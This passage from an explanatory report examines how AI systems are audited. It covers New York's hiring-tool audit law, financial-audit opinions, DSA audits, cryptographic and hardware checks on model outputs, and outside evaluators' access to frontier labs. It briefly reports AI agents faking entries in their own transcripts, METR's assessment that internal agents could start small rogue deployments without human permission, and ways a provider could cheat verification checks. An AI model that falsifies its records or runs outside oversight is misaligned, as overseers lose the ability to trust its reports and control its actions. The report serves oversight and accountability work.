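The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If two employers use the same software, the law might cover only the one that gives the score more weight. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They list seven reasons an outsider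 might find nothing. For example, the employer may have no such tool, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private.

Very different situations could produce the same count. Suppose that out of 100 employers, 5 post a good audit, 5 hide a bad one and 90 use no tool that the law covers. The chance that an employer with no posted audit is hiding a bad one is then about 5%. If instead 25 hide a bad audit and 70 use no covered tool, the chance is 26%. In both cases, the students would find five audits per 100 employers, close to what they did find.

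Other evidence also suggests that employers hide bad results. In interviews for a related study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then not posted the audit. One employer removed a report showing two groups below 0.8 before the students' search began. Employers have a plausible motive, since a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the researchers estimate that the fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, but only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8.

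But employers don't hide every bad result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because one audit can contain many ratios. Still, the calculation above assumes that nobody ever shows a bad result, which is too strong an assumption for New York.

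In 83% of the published audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose a tool selected 20 of 50 known Black applicants, or 40%, and the highest rate for any group is also 40%, so the published ratio of the two rates is 1. Another 30 applicants are of unknown race. If all 30 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 20/80, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.63. If all 30 were Black and the tool selected them, the rate would be 50/80, or 62.5%, and the ratio would be 1.56.

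With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The first calculation isn't the worst case, because it keeps the other groups' rates fixed. The ratio could be even lower if some of the unknown applicants belonged to the most successful group and all of those applicants were successful.

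The city did little to find out which explanation applied to which employer. In June 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit calling the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the right department, so a lack of complaints was also weak evidence that employers were complying. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems when reviewing the same audits.

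The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration can help establish whether the law covers a tool. The city could go further and require every employer to declare whether it uses one. A missing audit would then be much more informative, because the declaration would show whether the employer had a tool to audit.

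### The four opinions of financial auditors

Financial auditors often have to report on incomplete records and have standard ways to do it. In most countries, they follow the international standard ISA 705 when they can't simply approve a company's accounts. Their opinion depends on whether they found an error or lacked evidence, whether the problem is "material", meaning it could affect readers' decisions, and whether it is "pervasive", which roughly means it affects much of the accounts rather than one part.

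Suppose the council published an annual report with ten claims about its assistant, covering errors, privacy, waiting times and so on. An auditor could use the same four opinions:

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Equivalent for the council's report |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Enough evidence and no material error | The records support all ten claims |
| Qualified | A material error or gap that isn't pervasive | The records support nine claims, but the waiting times are missing |
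| Adverse | Errors that are material and pervasive | The records show that most of the claims are false |
| Disclaimer | Too little evidence, with possible effects that are material and pervasive | The council has lost most of its records |

A disclaimer means that the auditor gives no opinion. It doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong, although readers will understandably worry.

A qualified opinion works because a reader can set one part aside and use the rest. This is harder with a single number such as the council's error rate. In the statement "At most 5% of answers are wrong, except for 100 that we could not check", the 100 unchecked answers could by themselves push the error rate above 5%. The auditor should decline to confirm the 5% claim for the whole week and report separately on the 900 logged answers.

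Under ISA 705, the loss of the same evidence can lead to the same opinion whether a fire destroyed it or managers withheld it. But if managers refuse to provide evidence, the auditor must ask them to reconsider, take the matter to the people who oversee them, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If the possible effects of the missing evidence are still material and pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practical and legal, or otherwise issue a disclaimer of opinion. This seems a sensible model for AI audits, because the auditor can report how much evidence is missing without proving why.

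Some of the New York auditors were much less careful. Gerchick and colleagues describe one that said tools had "passed" its standards even when race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool on any criterion. A financial auditor with so little evidence would have to consider a disclaimer of opinion.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

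The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks of its recommendation algorithms. The overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

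The Act has no separate label for a disclaimer. Under Article 37(5), an auditor who can't examine certain elements, or can't reach an opinion, must explain why in the report. For example, if a video platform had deleted its recommendation algorithm's records for March, the auditor could still reach a conclusion about how the platform handled complaints, but the report would have to explain why the auditor couldn't check the algorithm for that month. Readers therefore can't rely on the overall label alone, because an important gap may appear only in the explanation.

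Companies have to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions, so a refusal could break the Act. But a company can remove confidential information from the public version of the report, while regulators receive the full version and the reasons for each removal. The public may therefore know less than regulators about what the auditor could not check.

### What courts infer from missing records

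Unlike an auditor, who can leave a question open, a court has to decide who wins, so it needs rules for missing evidence. American and European rules differ in how much weight they give to why the evidence is missing.

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The court can presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or tell the jury to do so, only if that party intended to keep them from the other side, and even severe carelessness doesn't meet that requirement.

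This fits the theory of disclosure fairly well. Once a court has found intent, it has ruled out an honest loss, so the silence is strong evidence. But intent is hard to prove, especially for someone outside the company. The judge in the Tesla case found too little evidence of intent. The rule probably would not have applied to the crash file anyway, because the plaintiffs eventually recovered the file.

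Intent matters less under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, once claimants have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

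If an app miscalculates an insulin dose and the manufacturer ignores an order to hand over the app's log, the court presumes that the app was defective, so the injured patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer is hiding a fault. The patient still has to prove the injury and, in principle, that the defect caused it, although the court can also presume causation if the injury is typical of such a defect. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence. If it never kept a log, Article 9 probably helps the patient less, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. But Article 10 also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and a defect is at least likely.

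The council's resident could not use these rules even if she lived in the EU. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss such as having to repay housing benefit.

An auditor should be careful about borrowing from either set of rules. A legal presumption exists partly to make companies keep and disclose records, and it can be fair even when the missing record would have cleared the company. If the council ignores a request for the 100 answers, the auditor can report the refusal and explain why it is suspicious. But reporting that all 100 answers were wrong would present a worst-case assumption as a finding.

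### A model conclusion for the council

Auditees often quote only the most flattering part of an audit, so auditors should state the limits of their findings next to the figures. Raji and colleagues report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100% accuracy across demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. That figure didn't cover the legal problems with how the company had collected its photographs.

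The conclusion should also state which version was audited and what period the audit covers. Gerchick and colleagues struggled to compare New York audits from 2023 and 2024 because, without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a tool had changed. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Local Law 144 lets an audit leave out particular periods if the omission is disclosed, so readers need the dates to know what the result covers.

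For the week in June, assuming the auditor could not recover any of the missing answers, the conclusion could read:

> The council claims that at most 5% of its housing-benefit assistant's answers are wrong. We could not confirm this for the week of 1 to 7 June 2026. The provider billed the council for 1,000 answers that week, but the council's log contains only 900. We checked all 900 against the benefit rules in force that day and found 18 wrong (2.0%). Depending on the other 100, the error rate for the week was between 1.8% and 11.8%. The claim is true for that week only if at most 32 of the missing answers were wrong. Of the missing answers, 95 date from Thursday to Sunday. The council says a disk was full. The server's records show a disk error on Thursday morning, but we could not establish that it caused the whole gap. If the assistant was as reliable after the error as before it,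 its error rate was probably below 5%. The log lists the same model snapshot, dated 12 May 2026, for all 900 answers, but we did not verify this independently. We found no differences in the system prompt or the benefit rules between the start and end of the week. The provider did not tell us whether its filters changed. Our findings do not cover other weeks or later versions of the assistant.

The council can get the first paragraph changed by having the provider supply 20 of the missing answers, which the auditor picks at random. If all 20 are right, the auditor can replace "could not confirm" with "the evidence supports" and give 3.0% as the upper limit for the week at 95% confidence.

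## Can technical proof replace trust in the auditee?

To reach a conclusion about the week in June, the auditor had to trust that the council had not edited its log and that the provider had served the model snapshot named in it. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust with evidence that an outsider can check, often without seeing the weights or the residents' questions.

### Commitments

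A commitment is a hash of a file that someone hands over before a test and that can later be checked against the file. Suppose the auditor hashes the 400 test questions together with a long random number and sends the hash to the council. The council does the same with its configuration manifest, and the provider with the model's weights. After the test, the auditor reveals the questions and the random number, and the council recomputes the hash. If it matches, the auditor didn't swap in harder questions after seeing the assistant's answers. The random number makes it hard to guess the contents of short or predictable files from their hashes, as the secret key does for logged answers.

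A commitment can convince anyone who holds the hash and later receives the file, provided they know when the hash was made and assume that nobody can find two files with the same hash. A computer that reads one gigabyte a second can hash a 64-gigabyte weights file in about a minute. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar use for private test sets. A company could publish the hash of its test set and show progress between models without releasing the questions.

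However, a commitment to weights doesn't show that those weights produced any particular answer.

### Tamper-evident logs

The council could hash its whole log every night and send the hash to the auditor. But a resident who wanted to check her own entry would then need the whole log, including other people's questions. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, avoids this. For a log with eight entries, it looks like this:

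| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top | h(1–8), called the root |
| Second | h(1–4), h(5–8) |
| Third | h(1–2), h(3–4), h(5–6), h(7–8) |
| Bottom | h(1), h(2), and so on up to h(8), one for each entry |

Each hash above the bottom level is made by joining the two hashes below it and hashing the result. The council sends the auditor only the root.

Suppose the resident's conversation is entry 3. The council gives her h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). She computes h(3) from her own copy of the entry, combines it with h(4) to get h(3–4), combines that with h(1–2) to get h(1–4), and combines that with h(5–8) to get the root. If her root matches the auditor's, the log contains her entry unaltered.

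She needed three hashes from the council because the log had eight entries, and 8 = 2³. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so she would need 20 for a log with a million entries (about 2²⁰), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described tree-based logs of this kind in 2009 and showed how an auditor can efficiently check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on both checks.

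The method depends on everyone seeing the same root. Otherwise the council could keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to residents. Publishing the root in one public place prevents this. The tree still works if the council deletes an old conversation and keeps only its hash.

A Merkle tree protects an entry only after someone has added it. OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own transcripts, and a Merkle tree would have preserved those fakes. The agents must therefore have no access to the software that writes the log.

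### Hardware that attests to a test

Some processors can run a program in an isolated, encrypted area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Even the owner of the computer isn't supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to let an auditor and a model provider work together without trusting each other:

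1. The enclave starts a known program. The chip signs a hash of that program with a key that can't be extracted from the chip.
2. The auditor and the provider check the signature. The auditor then sends encrypted test code and questions, and the provider sends encrypted weights.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the result.
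4. The signed statement goes into a public log.

The enclave hides the questions from the provider and the weights from the auditor. The provider can later run the public service in an enclave too, so that each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for grant decisions, where an applicant or an appeals board needs the evidence, much as the council's resident does.

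The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in an Amazon enclave. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They report a cost 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. By their own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. They expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

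Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge benchmark, while the 16-bit version on the graphics processor got 58.9%, though with a different context size. They suggest that a provider could test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model came from the full one. But the statement would prove only that origin, and the 7.5-point gap is a good reason not to assume that the two models behave alike.

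Everyone who relies on the result has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack such chips, for example by observing side effects of a computation. Running the same test on several makers' chips makes a false result less likely, but it also gives attackers more chances to steal the weights, since compromising one chip is enough.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

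A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a particular result without revealing its secret inputs. Whoever checks the proof has to trust the mathematics and the proof software instead of a chip maker.

It may seem surprising that a proof can be much quicker to check than the computation is to repeat. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, is a good example. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 5,000³ = 125 billion steps. Instead, the checker can pick a random vector r and test whether

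A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes about 3 × 5,000² = 75 million steps. If the numbers come from a finite set of about two billion values, as they do in one system described below, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks on committed numbers, so the checker doesn't need to see the weights.

South and colleagues used such proofs for test scores. The provider publishes a hash of the weights and a proof for each answer, and anyone can confirm that the same hidden model produced every answer. The provider can also combine the proofs into one that reveals only the final score. To save time, it can answer customers immediately and supply proofs later, or only when someone challenges an answer.

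*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and proves that the committed weights came from training on that data. An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. Checking whether any of 1,020 flower photographs in a training set resembled a copyright holder's image cost $108. Testing whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The researchers compare their most expensive audit, at $8,456, with the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company, at $13 million, but theirs covered one small recommender rather than a whole company.

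For a long time, language models were too large for this. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 23 days. Their estimate was probably far too high even then, because they multiplied the time for one proof by 2,000. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the same system could prove a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes.

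Proofs have since become much faster. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called them prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reported proving a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) give times for smaller models:

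| Source | Model | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 1 token | 2,781 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, without a graphics processor |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 seconds, after a one-off commitment of about half an hour |
| Solberg | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
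| FlashProve, according to Solberg | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds |

The systems differ in what they prove and what they keep secret. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default it checks only the token that follows each text. It also doesn't check the random choice of tokens, so someone could cut an answer short and the proof would still be valid. Solberg's system checks the whole answer, including where it stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends it for models with public weights.

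Hiding the weights also requires the provider to store a lot of data, about 32 bytes per parameter in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), or roughly 13 terabytes for a 400-billion-parameter model. *NanoZK* (2026) labels its GPU times for GPT-2 as projections, not measurements. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reaches 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the model's layers, and the result comes from a single run. If a proof covers 8 of 80 layers, a provider who changed one layer has a 90% chance of escaping detection, though one who replaced the whole model would be caught.

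The most important limit of Solberg's system is that it proves answers from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, to avoid rounding differences. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models came within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks. That may be good enough for the council, but only if the provider serves residents the whole-number version.

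### Recomputing a sample

Rerunning some of the requests and comparing the results takes less computation. The checker needs the weights and has to allow for rounding differences that can occur even when the auditee is honest.

With TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer at every 32nd token and compresses them to 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through the model once, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the numbers. In honest runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in their exponent, which sets a number's order of magnitude. When the model had a hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. The limit was 38 differences, so the method made no errors in these tests.

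The hardware tests used 400 prompts with each of three models. If all 1,200 cases were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.25% on the false alarm rate, or up to 125 false alarms a year for the council's 50,000 answers.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can cheat by generating the answer with a cheap model and then running that answer through the real model once to get the right numbers. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

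Token-DiFR, from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, makes it harder to cheat in this way. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, which is the starting value for the random numbers, they should pick the same token. They did so more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker computes

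gap = (highest total) − (total for the provider's token).

A gap between 7.31 and 7.29 probably comes from rounding, but a gap between 7.31 and 4.29 is suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

This method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens, about one long answer. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory. For one model that ran on two types of graphics processor, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 at a 1% false-alarm rate. The provider shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try several and keep the answer it preferred.

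*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method between recomputation and full proof. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate numbers by putting them into a Merkle tree, then reveals only the ones the checker asks for. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. But the method's security depends on different models producing recognisably different numbers, which is a weaker basis than cryptography.

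With any of these methods, checking a random sample can be effective. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check work from computers it didn't control. The project rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones, and the providers didn't know which batches it would check. If the council's provider sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, and the check can recognise each substituted answer, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The statistical identity tests described earlier would need about 2,500 answers.

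### Runs that never reached the log

None of these methods shows that the record is complete. Suppose the contractor tests ten system prompts, gets a zero-knowledge proof of each score and publishes only the best. The proof is valid, but the score is still too high because it was selected as the best of ten. Similarly, a Merkle tree of 900 answers doesn't show that the assistant produced 1,000.

One partial remedy is a gateway, a server that every request must pass through. It numbers each request consecutively and logs it before forwarding it, so a deleted answer leaves a visible gap. The council can enforce this fairly well if only the gateway holds the key to the provider's service, although an employee could still open a second account. A developer with its own weights can avoid a gateway more easily by running a copy of the model on another machine.

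The auditor can also ask questions as an ordinary resident and check whether the answers appear in the log. If the log is missing 10% of answers at random, 30 such questions have a 96% chance of turning up at least one missing answer. The questions have to look ordinary, or the council could make sure to log them.

The provider's bill showed that 100 answers were missing in June, but not which ones. If each bill also included the root of a Merkle tree of all requests served, the council couldn't replace a bad answer with an invented one. This works as long as the provider has no reason to help the council cheat.

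An auditor can similarly compare a developer's log with its use of computing power. This could reveal a large hidden training run, but probably not a hidden test. At the speed of the graphics processor in Schnabl and colleagues' study, a test with 400 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 10 minutes. If a developer uses 10,000 processor-hours a month and the auditor can account for 99% of them, the remaining 100 hours are enough for 600 such tests. Brundage and colleagues describe a highest level of assurance, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but say it isn't yet feasible.

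The final test on new questions, recommended earlier to guard against lucky scores, also makes hidden runs matter less, provided the council commits to its manifest before the auditor draws the questions. But the test covers only the current assistant. Checking a claim about the answers residents received in June still requires a complete log.

### Cost, secrecy and the wrong claim

The best argument for these methods is that they let companies keep their trade secrets. In the June audit, the provider didn't tell the auditor whether its filters had changed. It could have published a hash of its filter settings every day. If the hash had stayed the same all week, the auditor could have confirmed that the hashed settings hadn't changed, and nobody outside would have learned the rules. The auditor would still have needed an enclave or other evidence to know that those settings were the ones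 in use.

Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be, at least for an audit of the council's size. Suppose the auditor wants to verify 400 answers of 300 tokens each, and the retrieved rules bring each request to about 4,096 tokens:

| Method | Who can check | What they have to trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments and Merkle tree | Anyone with the file or log entry | The hash function and a shared root | Almost nothing |
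| Recomputation | Someone with the weights | Limits set using honest runs | Under $1 |
| Enclave | Anyone | The chip maker | About $7 and 18 hours to write the answers, with a much smaller model |
| Full proof with Solberg's system | Anyone | Cryptography and the proof software | About $26 and 10 hours |

Proving all 50,000 answers in a year would take one graphics processor 54 days and cost about $3,200. These figures leave out staff time and adapting the assistant, which would probably cost far more. It makes more sense to prove only disputed answers and recompute a random sample of the rest. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for on-demand audits, sampling for large streams of requests, and enclaves where people are willing to trust the hardware.

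The proof software can also contain mistakes. According to Solberg, Anthropic has a computer-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but has only tested the programs that carry out the protocol.

A more serious objection is that a correct proof can still support the wrong claim. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), these proofs give assurance about "a precisely specified computation". Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can prove that a model learned from the committed data, but not that the data was free of deliberately misleading examples. South and colleagues likewise say that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

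Suppose the auditor mistakenly scores the council's assistant against an answer key that uses last year's rent limits. A zero-knowledge proof could still establish beyond reasonable doubt that the committed model got 3% of the answers wrong by that key, even though many of the answers marked correct would give residents the wrong amount. The auditor can find this mistake only by comparing the key with the current benefit rules.

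## How much access do outside auditors of frontier AI get?

Nearly every check described so far needs the auditee's help, such as hashing the weights, keeping a frozen copy of the system running or handing over the complete log. The council's auditor can get much of this through a contract. Developers of frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may see. In 2026, several showed unreleased models and internal records to outside assessors, but on very different terms.

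### Two scales of access

Researchers proposed two scales for such arrangements in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much confidence a reader can have in the result. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception.

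Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to start with AAL-1, and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they know the work well but also stand to gain if more of it is done.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, instead rank what the evaluator receives. Their middle level uses grey-box access, which means a partial view of the model's internals, such as its log probabilities:

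| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They designed the levels to fit the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. On their reading, each of the three levels matches one of the standards accepted under the code, so even black-box access can count as appropriate.

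Evaluators also get very different amounts of time, from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, an evaluator may not be able to use deep access well, because it takes days to design new tests and repeat those with surprising results.

Neither paper uses the five questions that an audit has to answer, but their descriptions allow a rough estimate of what an auditor could establish at each level:

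| Level | Version tested | Other components | Changes during the test | What the logs captured | Whether the record is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| AL2 | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| AL3 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
| AAL-1 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| AAL-2 | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| AAL-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
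| AAL-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At AL1, the auditor can repeat control questions to detect some changes but has to rely on the company to say which version is being tested. At AL2, log probabilities make the comparison more sensitive. At AL3, the auditor can hash the weights if the company hands over the file. Charnock and colleagues also describe arrangements in which evaluators use white-box tools through an API and never hold the weights, so the company would have to compute the hash.

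The three access levels do little to show whether a company has been selective about the evidence it reports. An evaluator can inspect every weight in a model and still not know that the company ran the same test nine other times. Charnock and colleagues do recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, because others can then repeat a test and the company can't easily show only its best runs.

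The last row of the table also needs a qualification, because a company that never saved its records has not deceived anyone. An audit at AAL-4 could establish exactly which records are missing and still not recover what was in them.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what these models could do and how each company used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them hard to stop.

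METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

The companies could also leave the project silently at any point before approving any information for release. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the report would still cover four, and readers couldn't know about the other two. There is no evidence that this happened, but the report can't support a claim about every company that METR approached.

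METR was unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies affected its work. It let them remove or anonymise non-public information, and it disclosed a removal in the report only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, but outsiders can't check them.

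### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

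On 14 October, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and about redactions (information removed at the company's request). Its proposal for assessing alignment (roughly, whether models do what their developers intend) went further. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

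The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

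Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

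METR is the only evaluator so far with this level of access. Anthropic plans an intermediate tier for evaluators who receive less information but can still publish without approval. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

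The ban on customer data is easy to defend, because people who use Claude haven't agreed to let METR read their conversations. But it also prevents METR from reading the answers customers received, which would be the best evidence for a claim like the council's. The arrangement suits questions about training and internal use much better.

### What Anthropic removed

METR published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026, and the right to redact had very different effects across them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had few secrets to reveal.

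The assessors saw far more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the categories it had announced for METR's embedded team three weeks earlier were much narrower. METR had already worked on the assessment for months, so the work probably began under different terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

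Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw at Anthropic: benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, surveys of employees and records of how much code they wrote. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, although some particularly sensitive topics were off limits. In a small number of cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. The full report METR gave Anthropic was about 100 pages long.

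METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Readers can't check the second conclusion well because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. METR was not confident in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

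METR handled the redactions about as well as it could, by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, just as readers of GPT-4.1's benchmark score knew that 23 tasks were missing. But they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

This kind of access can still lead to public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

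### OpenAI's four assessors

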